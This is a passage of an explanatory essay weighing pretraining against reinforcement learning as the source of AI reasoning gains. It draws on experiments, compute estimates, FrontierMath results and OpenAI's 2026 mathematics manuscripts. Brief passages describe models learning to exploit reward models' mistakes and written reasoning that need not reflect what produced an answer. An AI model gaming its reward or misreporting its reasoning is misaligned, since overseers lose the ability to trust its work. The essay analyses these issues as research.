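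Ordinary training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as the calculation by Cai and colleagues predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding each solution by the share of test cases it passed. This left complete solutions extremely rare but no longer impossible. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model still succeeded less than 1 percent of the time for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved nearly all of the 100 test puzzles.

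The long plateau resembles the one in the parity experiments described earlier, in which the loss stayed flat while the network slowly learned. Learning could continue because each step had 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1 percent would produce at least one success in most steps.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial credit rose a little and stopped, and the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles helped only if those puzzles resembled the target. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the first family, which also involves finding patterns, but puzzles of similar difficulty about reading tapes as numbers did not.

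The new skills also had limits. In a second task, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing objects. After practising several complications separately, such as a moving box and gravity, it solved combinations of two of them 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with almost never beforehand. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

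Cai and colleagues overcame the same obstacle by using solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they gave the model they were training 256 attempts at every problem, selected 20 problems that it solved rarely or not at all, and fine-tuned it on the stronger model's worked solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

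The result agrees with the distillation comparison by Yue and colleagues, since the new reasoning came from a teacher. But a teacher can't help with an inference that nobody has made, and partial credit requires problems that break down into parts a program can test. Longer training is another option. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which it let a model solve letter-based visual puzzles that it had handled poorly before. But when Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics problems at the length limit used in training, the whole gain came from finishing within that limit.

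In these experiments, small models trained on mixed sets of mathematics problems mostly become more reliable. Models trained on one family of problems can learn procedures they almost certainly couldn't carry out before, if they have some way to earn the first rewards. These procedures still combine simpler operations that the models could already perform.

### The few tokens that carry the gain

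Most tokens in a solution barely affect the update. A token the model chose with 99.9 percent probability gets a push of 0.001 times the solution's advantage, while one chosen with 30 percent probability gets 0.7 times the advantage. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) attributes most of the gain from this kind of training to the roughly 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least sure how to continue.

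Unlike the loss on corpus text, the reward helps to separate hard decisions from arbitrary choices of wording. If the model assigns similar probabilities to "so" and "hence", both words lead to correct answers equally often and the training updates cancel out. If it assigns similar probabilities to two ways of setting up an equation, and only one works, the updates consistently favour that one.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a few token choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then had the untrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Whenever the trained and untrained models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice, which happened at about 4 percent of tokens.

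| How the solution was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Same first word, and the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Taking four percent of the tokens from the trained model recovered about 90 percent of the gain. The trained model almost always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain with no later help. This part of the gain doesn't look like a new mathematical ability. The rest is harder to dismiss, because the base model's own best guesses at the disagreements didn't match the trained model's choices. Each inserted token also changes everything that follows, and the solutions became nearly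 twice as long as the base model's.

With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. Borrowing a few decisions therefore kept more of the base model's variety, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that the training narrows the range of solutions a model tries.

### How little each attempt teaches

Checking an answer gives the model at most one bit of information, and only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10 percent the average is 0.47 bits, and at 0.1 percent it is 0.01 bits. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the early reasoning models trained on solutions of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. As models improve, they train on harder tasks that need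 longer solutions, so the information per token falls.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, writes in his post *bits per sample* that the information gained per unit of computation is the number of samples that computation allows times the information in each sample. Reinforcement learning does worse than pretraining on both factors for most of training, because pretraining gets a signal from every token.

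However, most of the pretraining signal concerns other things. The strongest base model discussed earlier has about 0.1 bits of reducible loss per token at the best-fit floor, roughly 1,000 times Ord's upper limit for reinforcement learning. An inference that comes up at one token in 100,000 and saves 5 nats accounts for 0.00007 bits per token, slightly less than that limit. If every training problem needs that inference, pretraining and reinforcement learning provide similar amounts of information about it per token. Pretraining still provides more to a model that never solves the problems.

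Checking the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than 700 kilobytes. That is too little to teach many facts, so the model's knowledge of mathematics must have come almost entirely from pretraining. But a model can in principle become more skilled by working on problems, because their answers follow from their statements. The small number of bits therefore doesn't tell us whether the reasoning was new.

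### What a checker can reward

Millidge's objection that reinforcement learning gives no signal for abilities nobody can judge applies to much of what people want from AI systems. No program checks whether a historical explanation is right or a research direction promising. Checking is imperfect even in mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls comparing final answers simple but brittle, because a correct solution in an unexpected format can fail the check.

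The checker also ignores how the model got its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a second model could tell from the written reasoning alone which answer it supported, and whether the reasoning influenced the first model's answer. Rewarding the final answer didn't ensure either. Both measures improved during reinforcement learning when supervised training came first.

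Developers can replace the program with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgments, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning problems. For the general version of R1, it used them to reward helpful and harmless answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to the same exploitation. Reward models also learn from human preferences, which brings back the limit of human judgment that checked answers remove.

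People can write checkers for problems they couldn't solve unaided. A programmer can multiply two eight-digit primes and ask the model for the factors, as on Yudkowsky's page, or ask for a proof that a program can verify line by line. The supply of such problems is unlimited, and many are too hard for anyone working without a computer. If the model ever solved one of these, training would directly reward superhuman inference, even if the right passage never appeared in a corpus. But skill at factoring might not help with other tasks.

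It is uncertain how far the gains spread beyond the problems that models train on. Yang's 20 models all practised on competition mathematics and became somewhat more reliable at physics, although almost all those with a disclosed training mix had at most about 1 percent physics in it. But physics problems with numerical answers are close to mathematics, and Yang could measure the improvement only because a program could check the answers. DeepSeek found R1-Zero limited in writing and in answering open-ended questions. Where no checker exists, people have to grade the results to find out whether the same training improves judgment. Human grading is slow and unreliable for abilities that the graders don't have.

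## Where the gains of recent frontier systems come from

The controlled experiments on checked answers mostly used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The companies that build the strongest systems often change pretraining, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on each question all at once, and they keep much of the detail confidential. Comparing released systems is therefore the weakest way to find out which stage produced a gain, but the only way at full scale.

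### How developers divide their computing power

Most developers used to use about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training (all later training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning on reasoning, which took off around September 2024, lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of the old kind. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

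Epoch uses this to explain why OpenAI very likely used less computing power for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required slow and expensive experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it applied the new methods to a smaller model. Epoch expected the reduction to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

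In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent about as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Toby Ord, who discusses the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind.

These shares cover only final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A stage's share of the computing power is also a poor measure of its share of the gain, since post-training made a large difference when it used only about 1 percent of the total.

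### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

Ord estimated the returns to computing power from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the score on AIME, a school mathematics contest. Using 100 times as much computing power to answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The second gain is roughly half the first, so Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That is a round figure, since a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,000 times. OpenAI's later graph for o3 roughly agrees with Ord's estimate, as four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

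By this estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. That was a good trade while reinforcement learning used little compute. The next table shows how total training compute grows, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total cost | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in total |
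|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times more pretraining, the usual step from one GPT generation to the next, was worth about 1,000 times more computing power at the answering stage. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, the same improvement would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Each step in this calculation is rough, and one of the earlier estimates came from a board game. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 version of the essay, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while the November version allows for one or two.

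Epoch replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence is thin, because Ord read the slopes off a few points on one company's graphs, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a method called Scaled RL improved scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If a similar change doubled the slope on Ord's graph, the 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch also points out that developers have put much of their effort since o3 into extending reinforcement learning to new subjects.

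The cost of longer answers also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at around a third of the cost.

Epoch agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, and observes that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into a single pass through the network. Models' ability to reason in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially, but Epoch doesn't think reinforcement learning is the cause and suggests that the trend may depend on larger models. If so, pretraining is probably still improving the kind of inference a model makes when it predicts the next token directly.

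### Comparisons that hold one stage fixed

The best comparison would test one base model before and after reinforcement learning. Ord comes close by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which he thinks probably share a base model. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its lead came from writing about 30 times as much. This agrees with Yang's finding that reinforcement learning often helps by getting a model to finish. The training still mattered, since the earlier model couldn't make good use of such long answers.

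The opposite comparison would apply one recipe to weaker and stronger base models. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, scored on or above the trend. This is evidence that more pretraining still improved models, although Meta and OpenAI use different data and methods.

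In a small comparison of the same kind by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the average test score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 9.0 points and that of a 12-billion-parameter model by 22.5 points. The larger model may have gained more because it had more to build on, but the two models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

Pretraining compute is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a base model. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion from before GPT-5's release, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were each pretrained with about 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, 100 to 200 times fewer than GPT-4.5. Yet Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that Kimi-K2-Base has about half as much reducible loss, at the best-fit floor, as DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underlying R1.

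### Main source or starting point

The case that pretraining still matters most is that a model learns through reinforcement learning only from problems it sometimes solves, so a better base model can learn from harder ones. Many apparent gains from reinforcement learning come from making existing abilities more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found in smaller models. Ord's estimates also imply that reinforcement learning could not feasibly replace even one GPT-sized increase in pretraining.

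The argument that pretraining supplies only the starting point relies on how much developers gained from each extra dollar. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so a larger base model was evidently not the fastest route to better performance. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch's reply to Ord adds that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. Ord himself writes that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, has a record of taking AI systems past human level.

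These cases are compatible, because pretraining could account for most of a system's ability while reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement between 2024 and 2025. The second claim is better supported, but it describes a period when reinforcement learning compute was growing from a very small base. It is therefore weak evidence about the gains from the next increase once the two stages use about the same amount of compute.

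### Problems that experts find hard or have not solved

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Its problems can take experts weeks, and a program checks the answers. On the original problems, GPT-5 Pro scored 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Epoch corrected or removed many problems in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). That matches 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

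The problems cover most branches of modern mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could match this score. But an expert wrote and solved each one, so the result is stronger evidence of superhuman breadth and speed than of inference that no person could make. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also describes some models reaching valid answers by a numerical shortcut that the problem's author hadn't intended.

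OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, but if OpenAI had trained on the 28, its models should have done better on them.

Unsolved problems are a stricter test. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important and difficult conjectures from 652 associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems, while four other leading models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

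In further attempts with larger budgets and other setups, Astra raised its total to five, for over $220,000 in all. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but proved two others in only one attempt out of three. Requiring a Lean proof probably makes these scores too low. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

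By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the models it tested had training data ending by June 2026, before anyone had published a solution, so Astra's solutions can't come from memory. They are the clearest cases of a model working out something no person had, though an expert might have solved some of the problems with another year of work.

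### Search, tools and the choice of question

Astra's success on these conjectures depended on more than its weights. It had up to 72 hours per problem, an algebra program, 476,000 mathematics papers and the ability to delegate work to copies of itself. It could also revise a proof until Lean accepted it, which let it use trial and error while answering, much as reinforcement learning does during training.

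Such help can change a score greatly without further training. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with standard software for running it and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its earlier reasoning. Web access also matters. In the older runs covered by Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system solved.

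A gain that looks like better training may partly, and sometimes mainly, reflect which problems a company chose to try. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra on open problems, including a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which are algebraic objects mathematicians had sought. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces.

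### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it published results on about one in eleven. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

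Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

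A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a related mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Researchers led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. The table gives the status of OpenAI's main claims.

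| Claim | Checked so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | Lean proofs | No peer review when announced |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Lean proof | Differs from the written paper |
| 372 problems, October | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Most of the rest; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | OpenAI has published the model's output | Experts are still working through it |
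| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, October | Nothing in public | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |

Even the verified proofs are compatible with both accounts of where the ability came from. Pretraining could not have rewarded a model for predicting a proof that nobody had written, but the model could have learned every technique the proof uses from the corpus. It could have learned to combine those techniques through reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker, and found the right combination through a long search.

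Synthetic data makes the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning even harder to separate. A developer can use a model improved by reinforcement learning to write worked solutions, then include them in the next model's pretraining text. The new base model would solve more problems before its own reinforcement learning, so someone comparing base models would attribute the gain to pretraining.
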